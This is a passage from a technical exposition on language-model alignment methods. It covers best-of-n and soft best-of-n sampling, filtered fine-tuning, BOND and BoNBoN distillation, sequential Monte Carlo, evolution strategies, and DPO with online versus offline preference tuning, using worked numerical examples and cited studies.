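Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely sample. If every possible text has a probability below one in a billion, the error at $n = 1{,}000$ is at most 0.002 nats.

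The formula also overestimates the divergence when samples have tied scores, however long the texts are. In the earlier two-token example, where one sample in five scores 1 and the rest score 0, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a sample that scores 1. The true divergence is therefore 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

The gain depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that no policy within a divergence $K$ of the reference model can gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The penalised optimum reaches this limit because multiplying a normal density by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean without changing its width. The table gives gains in standard deviations. The win rate is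 the chance that the selected sample scores higher than a single fresh one.

| $n$ | KL formula (nats) | Win rate, $n/(n+1)$ | Expected gain | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-n achieves 91 to 95 per cent of the largest possible gain, but each further gain requires far more samples. Choosing the best of four samples raises the score used for selection by about one standard deviation, and so does going from 1,000 samples to 60,000. The quality that the score is meant to measure can still fall as $n$ grows.

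### How close best-of-n comes to the penalised optimum

When no scores tie, best-of-n is the penalised optimum for the score $\log F$ with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, because the factor $F^{n-1}$ equals $e^{(n-1)\log F}$. Best-of-n depends only on how the samples rank, whereas the optimum for the original score also depends on the gaps between scores.

The best-of-n distribution and the penalised optimum coincide when $\log F$ is a straight-line function of the score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, without ties, they coincide only in this case. The scores must have a ceiling, and their distance below it must follow an exponential distribution. If the average distance is $s$, best-of-n equals the penalised optimum with $\beta = s/(n-1)$.

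The two methods also match exactly when every score is 0 or 1, because both then change only the total probability of success. In the two-token example, best-of-4 succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and so does the penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.57$.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by length, shrinks to zero as outputs grow longer. The proof assumed that tokens are independent and that the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. But the number of samples, $n$, must grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output requires about 22,000 samples and a 200-token output about 485 million. The score must also be a sum of local terms, so the results apply to a penalty for repeated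 words but not to a check that a proof is valid.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* reports simulations at more practical sizes, using random probabilities and scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

Best-of-n can still fall short of the penalised optimum when there are only a few outputs and their scores are very uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example with three outputs, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 reaches an average score of 0.24 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, while the penalised optimum reaches 0.32 at the same divergence. Best-of-4 moves a lot of probability to the middle output because it outranks the worst one, even though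 its score is only slightly better. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the penalised optimum only at about $n = 50$.

Ignoring the gaps between scores is a fault only if the gaps are meaningful. If the only evidence is which of two samples people prefer, any rescaling of the score that keeps the order fits that evidence equally well. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, therefore judge policies by their win rate against the reference model. They derive the policy with the highest win rate at each divergence from that model and find that best-of-n's win rate is never more than one percentage point lower, with the largest shortfall at $n = 2$.

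Soft best-of-n makes the gaps count again. It draws $n$ samples and then returns sample $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

A very small $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the reference model. With $\beta$ fixed, the output approaches the penalised optimum as $n$ grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$. At $\beta = 0.5$, 16 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.09 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same guarantee takes more than 60,000 samples, because the optimum then depends heavily on rare, high-scoring outputs that a small set of samples will miss.

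The random choice also makes the method less sensitive to an inaccurate score. In a small test with a weak reward model, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that soft best-of-n lost less quality at large $n$ than ordinary best-of-n.

### Fine-tuning on the selected samples

Best-of-n needs $n$ samples for every answer. A developer can instead select samples once and train the model on them. The model writes samples for many prompts, a program keeps those with high scores, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in them. The whole-sample score determines which samples are kept, but the token-level loss is the same as for any other demonstration.

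Fine-tuning a model on its own high-scoring samples is called filtered fine-tuning or rejection sampling. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023) keeps the best of $n$ samples for each prompt. ReST (reinforced self-training, 2023) keeps samples above a threshold and raises the threshold between rounds of fine-tuning. Meta used best-of-$n$ samples to fine-tune its Llama 2 models.

Filtered fine-tuning looks quite different from reinforcement learning, but with scores of 0 or 1 the first update is the same. Suppose the current model has just written $N$ samples and the program keeps those that score 1. Adding up the fine-tuning gradients of the kept samples and dividing by $N$ gives

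$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE estimate without a baseline, in which failed samples have a multiplier of zero. In the two-token example, the program keeps one sample in five, and every kept sample begins with b. The average push on the logit of b is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.08$, the same as for REINFORCE.

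Supervised training programs usually divide by the number of kept samples instead of $N$. If a developer keeps the same number of correct solutions for every prompt, this divides each prompt's gradient by its success rate $p$. The result, $\nabla p/p$, is the gradient of $\log p$, so a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate gets 50 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent success rate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the harder prompt only about five times the weight.

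Filtering's lack of a baseline matters mainly on easy prompts. When a choice of wording doesn't affect success, its average update is zero, but the variance of that update is proportional to the success rate $p$ without a baseline and to $p(1-p)$ with one. Filtering therefore has ten times the variance at a success rate of 90 per cent, but nearly the same variance at 1 per cent.

The match with REINFORCE also ends after the first update, because the samples then come from an older version of the model. Developers usually keep training on the same batch for many steps. With unlimited data and network capacity, the model would learn the reference model's distribution restricted to successful samples. The penalised optimum approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ goes to zero.

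In practice, a single round may achieve little. Gui and colleagues drew eight samples per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for dialogue and summarisation, and fine-tuned the model on the best of each eight. In theory, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model matches the best-of-8 distribution, which has a win rate of 89 per cent, but the trained model improved only marginally on the reference model.

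A likely explanation is that the training signal is small. Going from the reference model to the best-of-8 distribution lowers the average loss on the selected samples by exactly the KL divergence between the two, which is at most 1.20 nats per sample. By comparison, a 100-token sample with a loss of one nat per token has a total loss of 100 nats, most of it from choices of wording unrelated to the score. The experiment does not show how much repeated rounds with fresh samples would have added.

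### Learning the best-of-n distribution

Gui and colleagues got much more from the same draws by also using the worst of the eight samples. Under best-of-n, the log-odds of the best sample against the worst rise above the reference model's by an average of

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

or about 18 nats for $n = 8$. Their method, BoNBoN, penalises the squared difference between this target and the rise in the model's own log-odds. A model can satisfy that term by making both samples less probable, as long as the worse one falls further, and models trained on it alone drifted towards very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the cross-entropy loss on the best sample.

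In the published dialogue examples, the BoNBoN model wins about 85 per cent of comparisons with the reference model using only one sample per answer, close to the 89 per cent for best-of-8. Methods that trained on pairs without the extra term reached similar win rates only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The experiment used the same reward model to select the training samples and evaluate the results, so it tests how well BoNBoN copies best-of-n, not whether people would like the outputs.

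Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained Google's Gemma models to match the best-of-n distribution by minimising a mixture of two KL divergences. The divergence from best-of-n to the policy is large when the policy misses outputs that best-of-n would return. Minimising it is the same as fine-tuning on best-of-n samples. The divergence in the other direction is large when the policy writes outputs that best-of-n would rarely return. Substituting the formula for $\pi^{(n)}$ gives

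$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log F(y)] - \log n.$$

Minimising this is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the score is $(n-1)\log F$ and $\beta = 1$. Distillation in this direction therefore still needs a policy gradient or a similar method, but it replaces the raw score with a rank.

To save samples, Sessa and colleagues keep updating the model that supplies the target distribution during training. The best of four samples that are each the best of four is the best of 16, so five perfect rounds of best-of-4 would give the best of 1,024 while drawing only four samples at a time, though errors in each round would carry over to the next. They report that the method beat other algorithms for learning from human feedback on several benchmarks.

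### Selecting before the sample is complete

Best-of-n generates every sample to the end, even if the first sentence is wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each correct with probability 0.5, and only a fully correct solution counts. The model would need about a million complete samples to find one. If a program could check each step, the model could generate seven candidates per step and continue from a correct one. It would then complete a correct solution 85 per cent of the time, while generating about as much text as seven complete samples.

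In practice, checks on unfinished text are less reliable, but they can still greatly reduce the number of candidates needed. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best of several continuations block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between score and divergence to choosing among whole samples, with about a tenth as many candidates.

Picking the best block every time is greedy, so the resulting samples may not follow the penalised optimum. Sequential Monte Carlo aims to sample from that distribution. It writes many samples in parallel and pauses at intervals to weight each unfinished sample by how much its prospects have improved since the last pause. It then copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones. The exact measure of a sample's prospects is the factor $V$ from the penalised optimum, which is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's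 continuations of that sample.

In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, 100 samples begin as 40 with a and 60 with b. $V$ is 1 for a and 3.13 for b, so after copying and dropping there are about 18 samples with a and 82 with b. The model then draws the second tokens, and about 27 samples succeed. Each finished sample gets the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by the $V$ already applied, which is 2.36 for a success, 0.32 for a failure after b and 1 for a sample with a. Successful samples hold 65 per cent of the weight, the same share as in the penalised optimum. If the program weighted only finished samples, without pausing to copy and drop samples after the first token, it would be doing soft best-of-n.

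In practice, $V$ has to be estimated with a value model or trial continuations. Dividing by the earlier estimate at the end corrects its errors when there are many samples. With few samples, an early error can remove every promising beginning, and later weights can't restore them. The method requires generating one partial sample per candidate and computing the estimates at each pause. The fast power sampler in *Power-SMC* is a sequential Monte Carlo method that uses the model's own log-probability as the score.

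### Evolution strategies

The methods above, like the policy gradient, get their variety from randomly drawn tokens. Evolution strategies get it from random changes to the parameters. The program makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a small random vector $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to all the parameters of copy $i$, has each copy write complete outputs, and averages each copy's scores into a number $R_i$. It then moves the original parameters towards the changes that scored well:

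$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - \bar R)\, \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar R$ the average score. On average, this follows the gradient of the expected score, slightly blurred by the random changes.

The method needs neither token probabilities nor the derivatives that training normally computes by backpropagation (working backwards through the network), so it takes little more memory than generating text. Instead of working out which tokens raised the score, it must work out which parameter changes did. With a billion parameters and 100 copies of the model, the random part of the update is about 3,000 times as long as the part along the true gradient, so the method can work only if most of those random directions hardly affect the outputs.

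In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of evolution strategies to tune all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter language models without first reducing the number of dimensions. Many researchers had assumed that the method could not work on large models. They present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Success at this scale suggests that fine-tuning depends on far fewer directions than the model has parameters, though that alone does not mean the method needs less compute than a policy gradient.

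### When selection beats reinforcement learning

| Method | Cost of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, soft best-of-n | None | $n$ samples and $n$ scores |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | None, or a value model | Many partial samples and estimates |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Samples, scores and supervised updates | One sample |
| Distilled best-of-n | Samples, scores and updates towards the selected distribution | One sample |
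| Evolution strategies | Outputs from many altered copies, no backpropagation | One sample |
| Policy gradient | Samples, scores and policy updates | One sample |

Selection at answer time suits a developer who needs few answers, changes the score often or cannot alter the model's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues' tuning runs each used a million samples. Best-of-16 draws 15 more samples per answer than a tuned model that samples once, so it generates a million extra samples after about 67,000 answers. Training also has to compute updates, so best-of-16 takes more answers than that to use as much compute as tuning.

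Selection also requires scoring samples when the model answers. A reward model or a test suite may be available then, but an answer key for training problems can't score answers to a user's new problem. Filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can use the key during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with PPO, using a smaller reward model to score samples and a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Best-of-n moved much less far from the reference model than PPO for the same gain. But they warn against comparing methods by divergence alone, since a policy can move in ways that don't affect the score. At equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods' results looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak on the gold model.

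Selection needs the most samples when successes are rare. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns one in at most one of every thousand runs. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because each update starts from an improved model. It still needs some initial successes, which can come from easier prompts or partial scores for partly correct proofs.

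## Tuning on preference pairs without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on recorded preference pairs, so unlike policy gradients and best-of-n, it does not need new samples or a score for each one. Its loss is almost identical to the one used to train a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum.

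### Deriving the loss

Solved for the score, the formula for the penalised optimum reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

If a policy is optimal for some score, its probabilities therefore reveal that score, apart from the last term. That term is out of reach because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the loss on a pair with chosen sample $y_c$ and rejected sample $y_r$ becomes

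$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the reward model's output. Rafailov and colleagues call this replacement an implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals one of this form up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

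Computing the loss requires only four log-probabilities, those of the two samples under the policy and under the reference model. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and was at least as good at summarisation and dialogue.

### One update

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen sample by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected sample by 1. The margin between the implicit rewards is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, so the policy, read as a reward model, predicts that a labeller will choose the first sample with probability $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$. The gradient of the loss is

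$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big],$$

where the weight $w$ is the probability the policy still gives to the wrong choice, here 0.43. Gradient descent pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen sample with a multiplier of $0.1 \times 0.43 = 0.043$, and pushes down every token in the rejected sample with the same multiplier. If the two log-ratios were the other way round, the weight would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

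The example also shows that $\beta$ lets the policy move a long way, since the predicted preference is still only 57 per cent after the odds between the two samples have changed by a factor of 20.

GRPO's update has much the same form as DPO's. When GRPO draws two samples and only one is correct, their advantages are +1 and −1. But GRPO applies its multipliers to samples the policy has just generated, while DPO applies its own to samples from an earlier model or a person, with no importance ratio to correct for the mismatch with the current policy.

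### What the loss leaves open

Like the expected score, DPO's loss depends on the probabilities of whole samples, but like cross-entropy, it is an average over fixed text and uses no new samples from the model being tuned. DPO is preference tuning because it trains the policy to agree with recorded comparisons, but it does not directly train the policy to produce samples with a higher average score. It still changes what the policy produces, because the policy samples from the same probabilities that the loss adjusts.

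A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs and labellers have compared only two of them.

| Output | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.571 | 0.030 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.029 | 0.0015 |
| Never compared | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.9685 |

Both policies make the chosen output about 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a DPO loss of 0.55. But policy B writes the third output 97 per cent of the time. If that output is nonsense, B is useless, yet its loss is no higher than the other policy's.

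In reinforcement learning, if the third output became common, it would appear often in the policy's samples, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would rise (it is 0.30 nats for A and 0.78 for B). The reward model might score it wrongly, since nobody had compared it with other outputs, but developers could then collect comparisons that include it. With DPO, the probabilities of outputs outside the pairs depend on how the network generalises.

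Policy B also makes the chosen output ten times less likely than it was. This happens in real training too, and the gradient explains how. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) \propto |g_c|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r) \propto g_c \cdot g_r - |g_r|^2.$$

The gap always grows, by $|g_c - g_r|^2$, but the chosen sample loses probability whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $|g_c|^2$. That can happen when the two samples are similar, so that lowering the rejected one's probability also lowers the chosen one's, and the rejected one has the larger gradient, perhaps because it is longer. If $|g_c| = 1$, $|g_r| = 2$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 1.6$, the log-probability of the chosen sample changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected sample by −2.4.

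Lowering the probability of a chosen sample can be correct. The exact optimum of the penalised objective also does this when the sample's score is below $\beta \log Z$, because better outputs exist and should become more likely. The problem with DPO is that its loss doesn't control which outputs gain the lost probability.

### Fresh samples against recorded ones

Preference tuning is offline when it uses only recorded pairs, and online when the policy keeps generating new samples for comparison. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same loss for both. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that drives the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.

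The experiments used four public sets of comparisons, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs in place of human labellers. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, were trained on these pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model was first trained on the same pairs and then used to judge the policy's new samples. The large model determined the final win rates against a fixed opponent.

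On all four datasets the online policies reached higher peak performance, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Their lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline policies, because their results came from a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online policies used one setting. But the researchers did not match the amount of compute between the two, and sampling uses a lot of it.

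Their follow-up experiments rule out some simple explanations. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run step by step. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on general chat, so a wider range of samples was not enough. Pairs written by the finished online policy were much better texts, but they also helped very little. Offline training worked better when at least one sample in each pair came from the starting model.

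Tang and colleagues also tested how well the policies could rank the recorded pairs. Those trained offline ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with only about half for those trained online, although the online policies wrote better samples. The probability of the recorded chosen samples fell in every type of run, most sharply offline. This is less worrying for the online policies, because the probability was moving towards better samples that they had found themselves. The gap between offline and online training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

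A year later, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how up to date the model that generates the samples needs to be. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates they made before copying the new weights to the generating model. In offline DPO they never copied them, and in fully online DPO they did so after every update. They also ran GRPO fully online. For open-ended instructions, a reward model ranked the samples, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives results on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

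| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard score (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Fully online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random wrong one, with no human preferences involved. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 47.4 per cent to 53.7 with offline DPO and to 58.9 when the model was refreshed only every 100 updates. The two fully online methods scored 58.1 and 58.7, which is the same within the margin of error.

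Most of the shortfall thus came from never refreshing the samples, and the choice between DPO's loss and a policy gradient mattered much less. Refreshing them only occasionally is also more efficient, because many machines can generate samples in parallel without waiting for the next update. The chat results are less consistent than the mathematics results and don't support a ranking between GRPO and online DPO, because GRPO came last of the refreshed methods on one benchmark and first on the other.

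### Why fresh samples help

In the mathematics experiment, new samples help because every check adds a fact that the old pairs did not contain. Their advantage is much harder to explain when the judge is a reward model trained on the same pairs that offline DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either. They prove that if reward models and policies can express the same set of scores, and training finds the exact optimum, tuning on the pairs directly and tuning through a reward model produce the same policy.

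In practice, online DPO did better than offline DPO when the researchers tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. Both versions started from the same model and took the same number of gradient steps. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

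One possible cause is the missing KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Yuda Song and others that offline methods need pairs covering more of the possible outputs, because otherwise they fail to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but note that adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap. They also tested whether extra samples made the optimisation easier by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training, and quality barely changed.

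Their explanation is that judging a sample is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a few successful and failed routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while learning the route directly requires knowing the right turn at every junction. On this view, the reward model learns a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that follows from it. Offline DPO has to search all possible policies, including many that are not optimal under any simple rule. With unlimited data, the advantage of reinforcement learning should vanish.

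If this explanation is right, online training should not help where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, and the gain from online training shrank to about one percentage point. They then replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and the gain disappeared. A perfect judge of ROUGE-L would need the reference summary, and could produce the best answer by copying it.

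Both results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full ones, so the recorded pairs cover a larger share of them. And a reward model without access to the reference summary will predict ROUGE-L badly on new posts, so tuning to it is unlikely to help much. Better evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as large ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

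*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this reasoning. Several groups, including Swamy and colleagues, had found that DPO's implicit reward ranks unseen samples less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. The paper proves that a model can rank samples correctly without learning to write good ones, which counts against the natural explanation that the implicit model has the harder job because it must learn both. An implicit reward can put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 20, so if the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the tuned model may still solve it only once in 50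 million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network once. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. They trained a model with a billion parameters on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the ordinary reward model's 98.0 per cent, but the model generated no valid routes.

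Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, and synonyms compete for probability, so training that raises "bought" can lower "purchased" in the same place. In one experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When the researchers reworded the answers, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only 2 per cent of the time. With real chat data, the implicit models were also weaker on paraphrased and translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

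This answers Swamy and colleagues only in part. It offers another explanation for the lower ranking accuracy that they counted as evidence, but it tests judges, not tuned policies. The routes experiment strengthens the case against relying on the offline loss, because the model fitted its pairs perfectly and still could not write one correct answer. Nobody has yet cleanly separated the competing causes. The practical advice to refresh the pairs with the current model's samples is better supported, since doing so helped in all three sets of experiments on tuned policies, except in the special cases designed to remove the gain.

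### DPO as a token-level method

The log-probability of a sample is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, uses this to interpret DPO as a token-level method, in which each term is the reward for one token. The penalised optimum multiplies a token's probability by the ratio of $V$ after the token to $V$ before it, where $V$ measures the prospects of an unfinished sample. In a perfectly tuned policy, each term is therefore the change in $\beta \log V$ from adding that token.

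In the earlier two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, starting with b gets a reward of +0.16. The successful continuation then gets +0.43 and an unsuccessful one −0.57. Starting with a gets −0.41, and its only continuation gets 0. The rewards add up to 0.59 for the successful sample and −0.41 for every other sample. These totals differ by exactly 1, as do the samples' scores.

DPO expresses its reward in terms of tokens but learns from comparisons of whole samples, so a single comparison does not determine the credit that the first token receives at the optimum. The loss on one pair depends only on the sum of token terms for each sample. If both samples begin with b, that token's term cancels, and the pair gives no direct evidence about whether b was a good start. The division of credit between tokens becomes definite only when comparisons link enough different samples.

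Swamy and colleagues also conclude that, although DPO's rearranged formula removes the separate reward model, the policy still has to learn from the pairs the prospects of everything that follows an action. In reinforcement learning, a quantity that includes these prospects is called a Q-function, and it is often more complicated than the reward itself.

Some variants try to give DPO better information about individual tokens. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a different value for each token, set by an estimate of that token's reward, so the policy can move further from the reference model at some tokens than at others. This complicates the derivation because each token now has its own normaliser, which depends on the text before it. The two samples in a pair share a prompt but soon differ in their earlier tokens, so these normalisers do not cancel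 directly, and the derivation needs an additional result to remove them. An earlier variant, TDPO, instead adds a KL divergence to DPO's objective and uses no token rewards.

Zhu and colleagues report gains over the best competing method of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, three tests of how well models follow instructions. The token rewards in their practical version come from DPO's log-ratios, so the method redistributes the information already in the preference pairs without adding new judgements. To make the problem solvable, their derivation takes the unfinished texts from a fixed distribution instead of from the changing policy, so the method keeps DPO's main limitation.

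## Comparison with supervised and token-level training

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own samples instead of texts from elsewhere, and it gets one score for each whole sample instead of a target for every token. Most comparisons with fine-tuning on demonstrations change both at once, but either difference can occur without the other, which gives four combinations of training data and training signal.

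| | Signal for every token | One signal for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from elsewhere | Demonstration fine-tuning | DPO on recorded pairs |
| The model's own samples | On-policy distillation | Filtered fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model grades every token of the samples that the model in training has written. Filtered fine-tuning trains a model on its own samples that pass a filter. It belongs with reinforcement learning, even though its loss is computed per token, because the only new information is which samples passed. Samples from an older version of the model fall between the current model's own samples and text from other sources, and scores for single sentences or steps fall between token-level and whole-sample scores.

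A study that compares demonstrations with reinforcement learning changes both the row and the column of this table, so we can't tell from its results which change was responsible.

### Generalisation

The best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same amount of compute. The table gives the percentage of games won or navigation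 steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The gains from reinforcement learning in the card game were small and depended on a checking program that let the model revise its answer several times. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning added 6.0 points under the new rules, but with one round it added only 0.5. The collapse of the fine-tuned models is more striking, but a fall from 81 to 1 per cent is also suspicious, because a model that had only become worse at navigation would still sometimes choose the right direction.

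In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Then they gave the models the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. Success was close to its level on the original task in Sokoban and, for one of two models, in the card game. The models had kept the skill but were ignoring the instructions, which had never varied during training. When the researchers replaced the names of the four Sokoban moves with random words in each training example, the models learned to follow instructions they had not seen before.

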